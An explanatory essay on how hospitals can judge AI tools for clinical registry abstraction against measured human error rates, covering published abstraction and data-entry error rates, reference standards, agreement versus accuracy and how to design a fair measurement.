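# Using measured human error rates as the bar for accepting AI work

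## The human error rate as an acceptance rule

Hospitals send patient data to clinical registries, which are databases that collect the same facts about everyone with a particular disease or procedure. Usually a trained staff member, called an abstractor, reads the medical record and fills in the registry's form one field at a time. Each field holds a single value, such as a date of birth or a diagnosis. A hospital can now have an AI model fill in the fields instead, but it first has to decide how many wrong fields it will tolerate.

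Trade papers reported two opposite decisions about AI tools for clinical registries in the autumn of 2026. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine dropped a tool for its cancer registry after a pilot in which accuracy peaked near 80%. *Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Fairview, a Minneapolis hospital network, chose a system that fills in the registry fields and highlights the passages supporting each answer, which an abstractor then confirms or corrects. Fairview is starting with its stroke registry and plans to extend the system to cancer and cardiology after checking it against its own past data. Layer Health says the system's accuracy at other hospitals is above 98%, measured against audited registry data.

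If both percentages count fields, Nebraska's tool got about 2,000 of every 10,000 fields wrong, and Layer Health's gets fewer than 200 wrong. A hospital can't tell from either number whether the AI does better or worse than its own abstractors unless it also knows how often those abstractors are wrong.

### The rule and the case for it

The rule is to accept the AI's work if its error rate is no higher than that of the people who do the same work now. An AI that meets this condition has reached parity with them.

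Much of the rule's appeal is that a hospital can measure the human error rate. Clinical researchers have been counting people's mistakes in this kind of work for decades. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) found 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 with usable counts. A bar based on such a count is easier to defend than one based on someone's intuition that 95% is about right.

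The Society for Clinical Data Management (2023), in *Measuring Data Quality*, tells its members, who manage clinical trial data, that some errors will get past any set of checks. It also cites the Institute of Medicine's definition of quality data, which requires only that the data support the same conclusions as error-free data. A hospital that required zero errors from the AI would be setting a standard its own staff have never met, and the staff would keep making errors while the hospital waited for an AI that met it.

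That waiting does harm, and the best-known attempt to measure the harm concerns cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by two of the think tank's researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios the researchers ran. Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, which the researchers disclosed. Still, Kalra thought the right moment to introduce the cars lay somewhere between better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a bad crash could stall the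 whole technology.

The argument applies only partly to registries. The modelled cars improve faster the more they drive, and a hospital can't assume the same of a product it has bought. But a hospital that keeps the worse of two processes still keeps its extra errors and goes on paying for it. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023), a study of Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, gives an idea of the cost. According to HealthLeaders, the hospital's staff spent 108,478 hours in 2018 reporting 162 quality metrics, at a personnel cost of just over $5 million. Only about $880,000 of that went on the 26 metrics that someone had to abstract from charts, at about $33,900 each.

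The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has already compared software with human workers in this way. The bureau collects about 300,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries a year and gives each one a set of codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body and so on. Until 2014, its staff assigned all the codes. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, by Alexander Measure, an economist at the bureau, describes how the bureau tested software for the job. A panel of experts recoded 1,000 cases, and the bureau scored both the software and its existing process against the panel's answers. The existing process included a human coder, a regional reviewer, a national reviewer and automatic checks. The software did better on all five codes in the test. It was right 74.3% of the time on occupation, compared with 68.3% for the existing process,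 and 61.7% of the time on the event that caused the injury, compared with 52.2%.

An accuracy of 61.7% passes under the rule because the people were wrong more often, although it is below the 80% at which Nebraska's pilot stalled. A tool with 80% accuracy fails wherever the abstractors reach 90%. The bureau introduced the software gradually, letting it assign a code only when it estimated that its chance of being right exceeded a set level, and leaving the other cases to people. In 2014 the software assigned 26% of occupation codes and none of the other types. In 2018 it assigned an estimated 60% to 98%, depending on the type of code.

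### Abstraction and data entry

"The same work" can refer to very different jobs. In the hospital's decision, it refers to medical record abstraction. In *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records*, Zozus, Pieper and colleagues (2015) found no authoritative definition of the job, so they defined it themselves as a person searching a patient's record, on paper or on a screen, for data needed for a secondary use, such as research or a registry. Some of this is copying, but much of it requires the abstractor to categorise, code, interpret, summarise and calculate.

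A cardiac registry shows the range. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, worked with registries of the American College of Cardiology, which put hundreds of questions to the record of each patient. One question asks for a date of birth. Another asks why the patient came to the catheterisation laboratory, and the answer may depend on several notes that contradict one another. In a small pilot with three patients, a question about medical history or risk factors had on average 89 places in a patient's record where the answer might be. (Two of the team work for Carta Healthcare, the abstraction company that ran the study, and the other two advise it.)

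Data entry starts with a structured form that somebody has already filled in, so nobody has to interpret a doctor's notes. In single data entry, one person types the values from the form into a database. In double data entry, two people type the same form independently, and a third person settles the differences. Garza and colleagues found pooled error rates of 0.29% of fields for single entry and 0.14% for double entry, compared with 6.57% for abstraction. A hospital that used a data entry error rate as its bar for AI abstraction would be requiring the AI to make less than a twentieth of the errors that human abstractors make.

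### Deciding what counts as correct

To count errors, a hospital needs a reference standard, which is the set of answers it treats as correct. Without one, as Garza and colleagues point out, a difference between two sets of data is only a discrepancy, because nobody can tell which set is wrong.

Registry work has no ready-made answer key, so people have to make one, normally by reading the same records more carefully than they would in routine work. Matheson and colleagues had two certified abstractors answer every question separately, before either had seen the AI's output, and then discuss their differences until they agreed on one answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics went further. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the bureau hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in three different regions, who were not to discuss the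 cases with anyone. Experts in the national office then reviewed the results and settled the disagreements.

Comparing a model's error rate with a human one needs a reference standard that is separate from the human work under test. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026) had language models extract eight fields from 2,416 reports on procedures to remove clots from stroke patients. At first they used the hospital staff's own answers as the reference standard, and the best model scored 94.8%. But that standard sets the staff's error rate to zero and counts every difference against the model, even where the staff were wrong, so a model can at best tie with the staff.

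The team then gave a random 20 disagreements from each field to two senior stroke physicians and four medical students, with the physicians' votes weighted more heavily. The panel favoured the model over the staff on seven of the eight fields, which is good evidence that the first score was unfair to the model. The verdicts don't give an error rate for either side, because the panel reviewed only disagreements and never saw entries that the staff and the model had both got wrong in the same way.

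The same gap separates agreement from accuracy. Agreement is how often two readers give the same answer, and hospitals often have a figure for it because it needs no reference standard. It does say something about errors. If a question has one right answer and two readers differ, at least one of them is wrong, so the two readers' errors added together are at least as many as their disagreements. Writing $e_1$ and $e_2$ for their error rates and $d$ for the share of fields on which they disagree:

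$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

In Measure's account, the bureau picked its regional experts for their skill, yet pairs of them agreed only 70.4% of the time on average. Their disagreement rate $d$ was therefore 29.6%, and their average error rate was at least half that, or 14.8%.

Agreement between two readers sets a minimum for their average error rate but no maximum, because two readers who make the same mistake still agree. The cardiac abstractors in the study by Matheson and colleagues agreed on about 98% of answers, so their average error rate before reconciliation was 1% or more. The agreement figure doesn't show how much more, so a hospital can't infer a 2% human error rate from 98% agreement.

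### Calculating the error rate

With a reference standard in hand the arithmetic is easy. *Measuring Data Quality* defines an error as a data point that inaccurately represents a true value, and the error rate as

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\text{fields inspected}}$$

Practitioners often multiply this rate by 10,000, so that 1% becomes 100 errors per 10,000 fields. In the Society's worked example, an inspector checks two tables of data on the same 20 patients, one of demographic details and one of vital signs. The last row below was added to the Society's example.

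| Table | Fields inspected | Errors found | Errors per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Vital signs | 400 | 20 | 500 |
| Both together | 500 | 30 | 600 |

The vital signs table has twice as many errors as the other table but half the error rate, so anyone who compared the raw counts would send the wrong table back for correction.

The combined error rate also depends on the mix of fields. It is 600 per 10,000 because four fifths of the fields are vital signs. If the same people, with the same error rate on each table, abstracted 400 demographic fields and 100 vital signs, they would make 45 errors in 500 fields, or 900 per 10,000. So if a hospital measures its abstractors on one mix of fields and the AI on another, one can have a lower combined rate only because the mixes differ.

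An error rate also depends on which fields are counted. In another of the Society's examples, two vendors inspect the same database and each finds 10 errors. One counts 100,000 fields, including items such as the protocol number that the system fills in by default. The other leaves those out and counts 50,000, so their error rates for the same data are 1 and 2 per 10,000. Inspectors can also count errors differently. If the month and the year of a date are both wrong, one may record one error and another two. The Society recommends writing down the counting rules in enough detail that a stranger could reproduce the figure. The hospital therefore has to use one set of rules for both the abstractors and the AI, and a vendor's accuracy figure is of little use until the vendor has said what it counted.

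Suppose the hospital gets all of this right, and the abstractors and the AI both make 500 errors per 10,000 fields. The AI passes under the rule, but its errors could still be quite unlike the abstractors' errors. An error rate counts a wrong telephone number the same as a wrong cancer stage, so it doesn't show which errors are serious. It also doesn't show which errors occur together, because fifty unrelated slips and one misunderstanding repeated fifty times produce the same number. And it doesn't show who, if anyone, would catch the errors before they did harm. At Fairview, an abstractor looks at what the model has filled in, but a hospital that sent the model's answers straight to the registry could report the same error rate.

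## Choosing which human rate to compare with

A hospital that has never measured its own abstractors' error rate will probably start with a published one. Of the many published rates, the highest is more than a thousand times the lowest. An AI that gets 3% of fields wrong is much more accurate than some of these rates would require and much less accurate than others would, so the choice of human rate can settle in advance whether the hospital accepts the AI.

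### The pooled rates

The 6.57% error rate for abstraction comes from the meta-analysis by Garza and colleagues. They searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for studies that reported the numbers of errors and fields, or enough detail to work them out. The 93 papers they used yielded 124 error rates because 22 covered more than one database or more than one step of the work.

A plain average of these rates would treat a study of 500 fields like a study of 200,000. The usual remedy is to weight each rate by the inverse of its variance, so that precise estimates count for more. This goes wrong when errors are rare, because the variance of a proportion shrinks as the proportion approaches zero, and a study that happened to find almost no errors would get an enormous weight. The team therefore put each rate through the Freeman-Tukey transformation first. For a study that found $x$ errors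 in $n$ fields, it is

$$t=\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{x}{n+1}}+\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{x+1}{n+1}}$$

The variance of $t$ is roughly $1/(n+\tfrac{1}{2})$ whatever the error rate, so it depends only on how many fields the study inspected. The team then averaged the transformed values with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true error rate differs from study to study. Study $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

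where $v_i$ is the study's own variance and $\tau^2$ is the variance between studies. Converting the average back gives a pooled error rate. The team dropped nine papers whose results lay unusually far from the rest, which left 84.

| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval | Range, errors per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record abstraction | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% | 70 to 2,784 |
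| Optical scanning (software reads paper forms) | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% | 2 to 358 |
| Single data entry | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% | 4 to 650 |
| Double data entry | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% | 4 to 33 |

The confidence interval for abstraction, 5.5% to 7.7%, describes the uncertainty in the average, not the range where most teams of abstractors fall. The individual rates run from 0.7% to almost 28%, and the top quarter start at about 9%. A companion paper, *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), reports an $I^2$ of 0.998 for the abstraction studies, which means that real differences between the studies account for about 99.8% of the variation and sampling chance for the rest. When the variance between studies ($\tau^2$) is that much larger than each study's sampling variance ($v_i$), the studies get nearly equal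 weights. The 6.57% is therefore close to an unweighted average of more than 60 very different operations, and a hospital has no particular reason to think its own abstractors' error rate is near it.

The average error rate also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. The dissertation *Data Accuracy in Medical Record Abstraction* (Nahm, 2010) summarised the same literature with the outliers left in. The median abstraction error rate was 6.47%, but the mean was 9.60% because a few rates were very high, with half the fields wrong in the worst case. An AI with an 8% error rate would meet a bar set at the mean but not one set at the median.

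### Why abstraction produces the most errors

Someone typing from a form can see the answer, but an abstractor has to find it in a medical record that may be incomplete or unclear. Zozus and colleagues reviewed 155 articles and collected 292 distinct factors that people thought affected the accuracy of abstraction. Several are faults in the record, such as missing pages, contradictory notes and hedged diagnoses like "possible infarction". Some clinicians record only abnormal findings, so the abstractor has to decide whether a missing result means that the patient was fine or that nobody checked.

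The information an abstractor finds often isn't in the form the field requires. Nahm and two reviewers examined 250 fields from the data collection forms of nine clinical trials to see what filling in each one involved. For 39% of the fields, the abstractor could copy the value directly. For the other 61%, the abstractor had to convert the information by comparing values, categorizing them, interpreting them or doing a calculation. Even a patient's age may need calculating if the record gives only a date of birth and the date of a visit.

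The fields that needed conversion drew on an average of 2.6 separate pieces of information. One field, which asked which of a trial's entry criteria the patient had failed to meet, drew on 45. Nahm estimated that 9% of the fields could exceed what people can hold in working memory. About three quarters of the fields that needed conversion had no aid on the form, such as a worksheet.

Nahm didn't count errors on these fields, so mental load is only a plausible explanation for abstraction errors. Hardly anyone has tested the other explanations either. When Zozus and colleagues looked for studies that had tested any factor's effect, they found only ones from 1977 and 1989.

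Later checks are also less likely to catch abstraction errors than typing errors. A computer can flag a body temperature of 370 degrees, but if an abstractor copies a believable temperature from the wrong day, somebody has to go back to the record to find the mistake.

### Which way the pooled rate leans

Only eight of the 93 papers in the meta-analysis compared methods under controlled conditions. Most of the others mentioned an error rate while reporting something else. Teams that measure their errors are probably more careful than teams that don't, and a team with an embarrassing rate has a reason not to publish it. Garza and colleagues therefore expect the published rates to be too low, which they note matters to anyone using them as an acceptance level. A bar of 6.57% may be lower than the error rate in ordinary practice. An AI with a 7% error rate would fail but might still make fewer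 errors than abstractors at a hospital that has never measured theirs.

Such hospitals are probably common. Zozus and colleagues looked at 36 clinical studies from 2011 and 2012 that used abstracted data, and only three reported how often a second abstraction differed from the first.

The age of the literature, by contrast, may make the published rate too high. The meta-analysis stops at 2008, around the time that abstractors were moving from paper forms to web forms that flag odd values as they type. Garza and colleagues think these checks would probably lower the abstraction rate. In Nahm's figures, single data entry averaged 23 errors per 10,000 fields with on-screen checks and 158 without them. Abstraction would presumably improve less, because many of its errors are believable values. Still, a bar of 6.57% could be too lenient for a hospital with modern software, and we can't tell from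 the old papers whether this effect is larger or smaller than the reporting bias.

Reading error rates out of papers is itself a sort of abstraction, and it has its own errors. One person did it for the meta-analysis, then reread a tenth of the papers at least a year later. Agreement between the two readings was 97% for the number of fields but only 85% for the number of errors.

### Abstraction under quality control

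People can achieve error rates much lower than 6.57%. The main evidence is a study of newborns in opioid withdrawal and their mothers, described in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022). Abstractors at 30 US sites worked through the records of about 1,800 infants. Before the abstractors started, the organisers set a limit of 4.93% on the error rate and wrote a guide to where each value should be in the record, with second and third places to look if it wasn't there.

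Sixty-nine abstractors were trained with a worked example and two test cases. Only 23% of them met the limit during training, according to *Training as an Intervention to Decrease Medical Record Abstraction Errors Multicenter Studies* (2020), a summary from ECHO, the US child health programme behind the study.

Checking then continued throughout the study. Each site paused after its first few cases while a second abstractor redid up to three of them without seeing the first set of answers. Software listed every difference, and the two abstractors went through the list on a video call with the coordinating centre, looking up the disputed values in the record. After that, the centre picked one case at random from every 25 to check the same way. A site that exceeded the limit had to repeat the check on three more cases, and if it failed again, its abstractors had to retrain. Twelve of the 30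 sites had to repeat at least one check.

The checks covered 215 cases and found 2,394 differences. The first abstractor was wrong in 573 of them, an error rate of 3.0% for fields that contained a value, or about 1.2% if blank fields are included. When the team later pooled the sites' rates to compare them with the literature, the rates were 2.57% for filled fields and 1.04% for all fields. The error rate on filled fields fell by about half a percentage point with each round of checks.

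It is hard to say how much of this is due to the training and checking, because every site had both. The abstractors' experience may also have helped, since the organisers had asked each site to use its most experienced coordinator, and several abstractors were nurses who knew these patients well. The software listed only differences between the two abstractors, so it missed any mistake they both made, and the true error rate may be higher than the measured one. But the checks also fell disproportionately on each site's first cases and on sites that had already failed once, which would make the measured rate too high for the study as a whole. Even the highest figure, 3.0%, is less than half the pooled rate from the literature.

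### Other published rates

Some published error rates are unsuitable because they come from different work, even when the task has a familiar name. *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases* (Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin, 2008) used double entry to look for errors and found rates from 2.3% to 26.9%. The lowest is about eight times the pooled rate for single data entry. Some of the errors came from misreading the original documents, so the job involved interpretation as well as typing.

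Error rates for single data entry also vary widely. In *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012) compared several ways of entering questionnaires from 200 Danish hip patients. With single entry, the error rate was 3.7 per 10,000 fields for tick boxes and 67 per 10,000 for handwritten numbers, though the second figure rests on two errors in 297 fields. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* reports average rates of 50 and 70 per 10,000 for the two kinds of record in a 2015–2016 tobacco survey in Tamil Nadu, India.

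Other figures look alarming because they count documents that contain any error, rather than wrong fields. People who write systematic reviews copy results from research papers into tables, which is fairly similar to abstraction. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reports error rates of up to 50% for this work. The 50% comes from a study in which a statistician checked a set of systematic reviews and found errors in half of them. That figure counts a review with one wrong number in hundreds the same as a review full of mistakes, so a hospital can't compare it with an AI's error rate per field.

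The error rate per person can be much higher than the error rate per value in the same data. In *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, four study sites entered their data twice and counted errors both ways. At Gambissara, 7.85% of participants had at least one error in their data, but only 212 of about 1.4 million values were wrong, or 0.015%. At Dioro, 44% of participants had an error and 2.1% of values were wrong. A hospital that compared an AI's error rate per value with the 44% figure could accept an AI that got 40% of values wrong, when the human rate was 2.1%.

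### One AI, several verdicts

Suppose an AI abstraction tool makes 300 errors per 10,000 fields (3%), and the hospital accepts it if it does no worse than people.

| Human process | Errors per 10,000 fields | Does the AI pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction, mean of published rates with outliers | 960 | Yes |
| Abstraction, pooled rate | 657 | Yes |
| Abstraction under quality control, filled fields | 257 | No |
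| Abstraction under quality control, all fields | 104 | No |
| Single data entry | 29 | No |
| Double data entry | 14 | No |

Every rate in the table comes from people's real work, so a vendor and a sceptic could each cite one honestly and reach opposite conclusions. The hospital should therefore choose which rate to compare the AI with before it sees the AI's results.

The AI's failure against the rate of 257 is less clear than it looks in the table, because the confidence interval for that rate runs from 188 to 335, which includes the AI's 300. The AI would narrowly pass against the same study's simple count, which was 304 without pooling by site. The row for all fields applies only if the AI's 3% also includes blank fields. Failing the two data entry rows is weak evidence against an abstraction tool, since human abstractors nearly always fail them too.

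### Finding the right comparator

The human rate should come from the same task as the AI's, with the same kind of fields filled in from the same kind of record. In the study of newborns, abstractors got 2.6% of filled fields wrong for infants treated with drugs and 3.6% for the others. The team attributes this to hospitals storing doses in structured fields and describing other kinds of care in free text, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for errors clustering together. If the AI will handle only the easy fields, the hospital needs the human rate on those fields.

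The human error rate should also come from the same stage of the work as the AI's. A clinical trial's "database error rate" often misses mistakes made during abstraction, when someone copies data from medical records onto a form. *Quantifying data quality for clinical trials using electronic data capture* (Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham, 2008) explains that the most common method has been to compare the completed form with the database. Any mistake the abstractor wrote on the form then counts as correct.

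A rate also comes from too late in the process if somebody has already corrected the data. The West African sites reported a final entry error rate of 0% after a supervisor had fixed every error that double entry revealed, and an AI's raw output could never beat that. If abstractors' work goes through checks before it reaches the registry, the hospital should put the AI's work through the same checks and then compare the error rates. Comparing both before the checks is a reasonable second choice, but it assumes the checks catch the AI's mistakes as readily as people's.

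The human rate should also come from the people who would do the work in an ordinary week, not from the department's best abstractor or a group of trainees. In the newborn study, most abstractors were over the 4.93% limit during training, but the study's average error rate was later well under it.

Job titles and years of service are poor substitutes for measured error rates. Some researchers have argued that only registered nurses should abstract records, but the experienced abstractors whom Zozus and colleagues consulted generally rejected the idea, though the nurses among them were more inclined to agree. In one study that Mathes and colleagues reviewed, people with little, moderate and substantial experience of extracting data for systematic reviews all had error rates of about 25%.

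The right human rate depends on what the hospital would do if it rejected the AI, which is perhaps the hardest thing to settle. Suppose its abstractors work without any checks and get 6% of fields wrong, while the AI gets 4% wrong. The AI fails when compared with abstraction under quality control, but if the hospital rejects it for that reason and changes nothing else, 6% of fields will still be wrong. The hospital should therefore compare the AI with its own unchecked abstractors.

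One objection to using a hospital's own error rate as the bar is that the bar is most lenient where abstraction is worst. The objection has some merit, because those hospitals could often improve their own work fairly cheaply. Garza and colleagues didn't measure the cost of their checks, but they estimate that a site with 100 cases would have had to abstract only seven of them twice, provided it passed every time. It would also have spent an hour in a meeting after each round. A hospital that is willing to do this should hold the AI to the error rate it expects to reach. If a hospital with no such plans used that stricter rate, it could reject an AI that makes fewer errors than its present process.

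Sometimes nobody would abstract the records without the AI, for instance when a researcher wants data from 50,000 old charts but has money for only 500. There is then no human process to match, and the researcher has to ask whether data with the AI's error rate would be good enough for the purpose.

A published rate will seldom fit a hospital exactly, since no other hospital has quite the same form, staff and checks. The hospital can still use it to catch a mistake in its own measurement. If it finds that its abstractors get only 0.3% of fields wrong, and published rates are much higher, it has quite possibly counted only their typing errors.

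## Measuring the human rate on the work in question

Suppose a hospital has decided to compare the AI with its own abstractors, working as they do now. It can measure their error rate, and the AI's, in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of records from the work the AI would take over.
2. Collect the answers that abstractors gave for those records under normal conditions.
3. Have other people build a reference standard without seeing the abstractors' answers or the AI's.
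4. Write down what counts as a field and what counts as an error, before anyone sees a result.
5. Score the abstractors and the AI by the same rules, without telling the scorer whose answers are whose.

### Sampling ordinary work

The simplest way to measure ordinary work is to use records that the abstractors finished before anyone planned the test, because people who know their mistakes will be counted may take more care. The trainers at ECHO suggested this as one possible reason why abstractors in the newborn study did better on their training cases than expected from the published rates. If the abstractors have to work on new records for the test, the hospital can at least avoid telling them which ones it will check.

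The patient's record may have grown since the old work was done. An AI reading it today could find a pathology report that arrived a week after the abstractor finished, so the hospital should give the AI only what the abstractor could have seen.

The sample also has to include the difficult records. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains that a study of only very healthy and very sick patients makes a test look better than it will be in use, because the cases in between are usually the hardest. In registry work, the difficult records might be those of transferred patients. Some babies in the newborn study arrived with paper records, which hospitals scanned, and abstractors had to read every page because they couldn't search the scans.

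Separate human rates for each kind of field are helpful, but working them out requires enough fields of each kind. Matheson and colleagues found that their model's accuracy fell from 96% on the simplest category of cardiac registry question to 62% on the most complex. They didn't record how often the abstractors agreed within each category, so we can't tell whether people had trouble with the same questions.

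### Describing the people

AI developers run into similar problems when they compare a model with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its section on human baselines draws heavily on work by Wei and colleagues, who had found reports that described a model as scoring "above human average" but left out how expert the humans were. Under the standard, developers report how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers also report how much time these people had, what tools they could use, what reward they got for doing well, and any way their test differed from the model's.

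Recruitment, pay and rules about tools can change what a human score means. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. It paid $70 to those whose answers passed quality checks and banned search engines and AI tools. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact checkers through the online platform Prolific, paid them £15 an hour and let them use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. The second paper calls its result a human baseline, but that result partly measures people working with AI.

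A hospital should record the same kinds of facts about its abstractors. If one abstractor did two thirds of the sampled records, the result is mostly that person's error rate. If the abstractors' software normally suggests answers, they should keep using it during the test, since the hospital wants to know how well its present process works.

The hospital shouldn't copy everything in the standard, though. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving people enough time, good tools and strong incentives to do their best, because a weak human score could make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the hospital paid its abstractors a special bonus for accuracy during the measurement, it would probably record an error rate lower than their usual one. The AI could then fail even though it makes fewer errors than the abstractors normally do.

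### Building the reference standard

The FDA recommends that experts who construct a reference standard do it independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen. For a registry, this means the experts read the patient's record and fill in the form themselves.

It's quicker to show an expert the existing answers and ask which are wrong. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of 49 ultrasound reports with a 185-field form, used human abstraction that experts had verified. But an expert checking answers this way may let through a plausible one that they wouldn't have written themselves. The reference standard then keeps some of the abstractors' mistakes, or some of the AI's if the expert started from the AI's answers.

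Another option is to make up test records with known answers, as ECHO did for its training. The trainers point out that a second abstraction of a real record measures only reliability, because the second person is as likely to be wrong as the first. Training can make abstractors more consistent but less accurate if it teaches them all the same wrong choice.

Test records take a long time to prepare, however, and are hard to make realistic. The seven training cases took 54 hours of abstraction and seven hours of checking that nothing identified the patients. Staff had filled gaps with pages from other patients' records, and trainees noticed that some babies had more than one gender listed and some weights didn't change for days.

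Sometimes a record doesn't settle the answer, and abstractors have to rely on their written guide. In one training case, the record described the mother's prenatal care as "limited". Many trainees entered "inadequate", but the guide required "unknown" when the record gave no other detail. In another case, the record didn't show who had taken the baby home. The form had no option for "unknown", and most trainees entered a parent.

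The first is an abstractor's error, because the guide covered it. The second is a fault in the form, and the fairest solution is probably to drop the field for both the abstractors and the AI. The trainers also came to believe that abstractors who regularly cared for these babies had relied on their clinical knowledge instead of the guide. An AI could likewise rely on its general medical knowledge, so it needs the same guide.

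The main obstacle to measuring the human rate is the labour. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) describes eight months of work with nine researchers on seven cancer projects who were trying to extract data from patients' notes with a language model. A patient could have as many as 500 notes. The paper calls labelling a sample by hand "a major time and resource bottleneck", and the researchers preferred quick checks. One of them checked the output for five patients at a time and planned to run 100 once the instructions seemed right.

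That is a sensible way to improve the instructions, but it doesn't give an accuracy figure, as Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge. The researcher keeps changing the instructions and stops when the results look good. Someone who checks only what the AI has extracted may also never notice the facts it missed.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Even careful experts make mistakes. Take fields with a yes-or-no answer, and suppose that the AI is wrong at rate $e$ and the reference standard at rate $r$. The AI appears to be wrong whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, the AI's apparent error rate is

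$$e(1-r)+r(1-e)$$

If both rates are 2%, the apparent rate is 3.9%, and half of the AI's apparent errors are really mistakes in the reference standard. An AI that had to stay under 3% would fail, although its true rate is 2%. (The apparent rate is very slightly higher for fields with more than two possible answers, because two wrong answers can differ from each other.)

A comparison with people holds up much better. If the abstractors have an error rate of $h$ and the hospital scores them against the same reference standard, the difference between the two apparent rates is

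$$(e-h)(1-2r)$$

With $r$ at 2%, the apparent difference is only 4% smaller than the true one, and whichever side makes fewer errors still has the lower measured error rate. This is a good reason to score the abstractors and the AI against the same reference standard. If a hospital scored only the AI and compared the result with a published human rate, mistakes in the hospital's reference standard would affect only the AI's measured rate.

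But errors often aren't independent, because a badly written note can mislead everyone who reads it. Let $s$ be the share of yes-or-no fields on which the AI and the reference standard are both wrong. The AI's apparent error rate is then

$$e+r-2s$$

The table shows what happens when $e$ and $r$ are both 2%.

| Share of the reference standard's mistakes that the AI repeats | Apparent AI error rate |
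|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 3.9% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

Once the AI repeats more than half of the reference standard's mistakes, it looks more accurate than it is. If it repeats all of them and makes no others, it gets a perfect score.

Abstractors can also repeat the reference standard's mistakes, especially if they trained with the experts who set it. Suppose the abstractors' true error rate is 3% and they repeat half of the standard's mistakes. Their apparent rate is still 3%. An AI with a true rate of 2% and independent errors has an apparent rate of 3.9%, so it fails despite making a third fewer errors than the abstractors. The hospital can reduce this risk by finding its experts in another department or hospital, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics used coders from three different regions.

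### Why agreement isn't enough

If a hospital avoids the cost of a reference standard by checking only how often the AI agrees with its abstractors, it can't work out the error rate of either. The FDA gives an example with 220 patients, in which a new test and an existing method agree on 211, or 95.9%. A reference standard then shows that both were wrong about seven of those 211. In total, the new test made eight errors and the existing method made 15.

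Having an expert settle only the disagreements doesn't solve the problem, because it misses the errors that both methods make. In the example, the methods disagree nine times, and the reference standard supports the new test in eight of them. Counting the seven shared errors, the existing method made about twice as many errors as the new test (15 against 8), but the disagreements alone would suggest it made eight times as many.

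Some investigators then correct the existing method's answers wherever the expert ruled against it, and recalculate the agreement. In the example, agreement rises to 99.5%, although the new test is right about only 96.4% of patients. As the FDA points out, agreement would also rise if investigators settled the disagreements by tossing a coin, because changing answers only where the two methods disagree can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

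The FDA describes a design that works with fewer expert checks, in which experts review all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Suppose the AI and the abstractors disagree on 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no fields, and the experts find that the AI was wrong on 200 of these and the abstractors on 300. The experts also check 950 of the 9,500 fields where the two agreed and find 10 shared mistakes, which suggests about 100 in total. Adding those 100 to each count gives an error rate of about 3% for the AI and about 4% for the abstractors.

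The experts have checked 1,450 fields instead of 10,000, but the estimate is rougher because each shared mistake in the sample represents ten. The experts also shouldn't know which fields were disagreements, or they may check those more carefully.

Another problem with agreement is that it is high by chance when one answer dominates. If a complication is rare and two readers each write "no" for a random 95% of patients, they will agree on 90.5% of patients without having read anything. Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this:

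$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026), two people checked 199 abstracts of research papers for the name of a database. They agreed on 176, or 88%. The published scores imply that both found no name in 150 of those 176 and both found one in the other 26. Chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement, so kappa is about 0.63.

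The researchers then used the 176 abstracts as a gold standard for the language model, although they also compared the model with each person separately on the full set. The 176 abstracts can't give a human error rate, because both people automatically score 100% on them. They also leave out the other 23 abstracts, which were probably the hardest.

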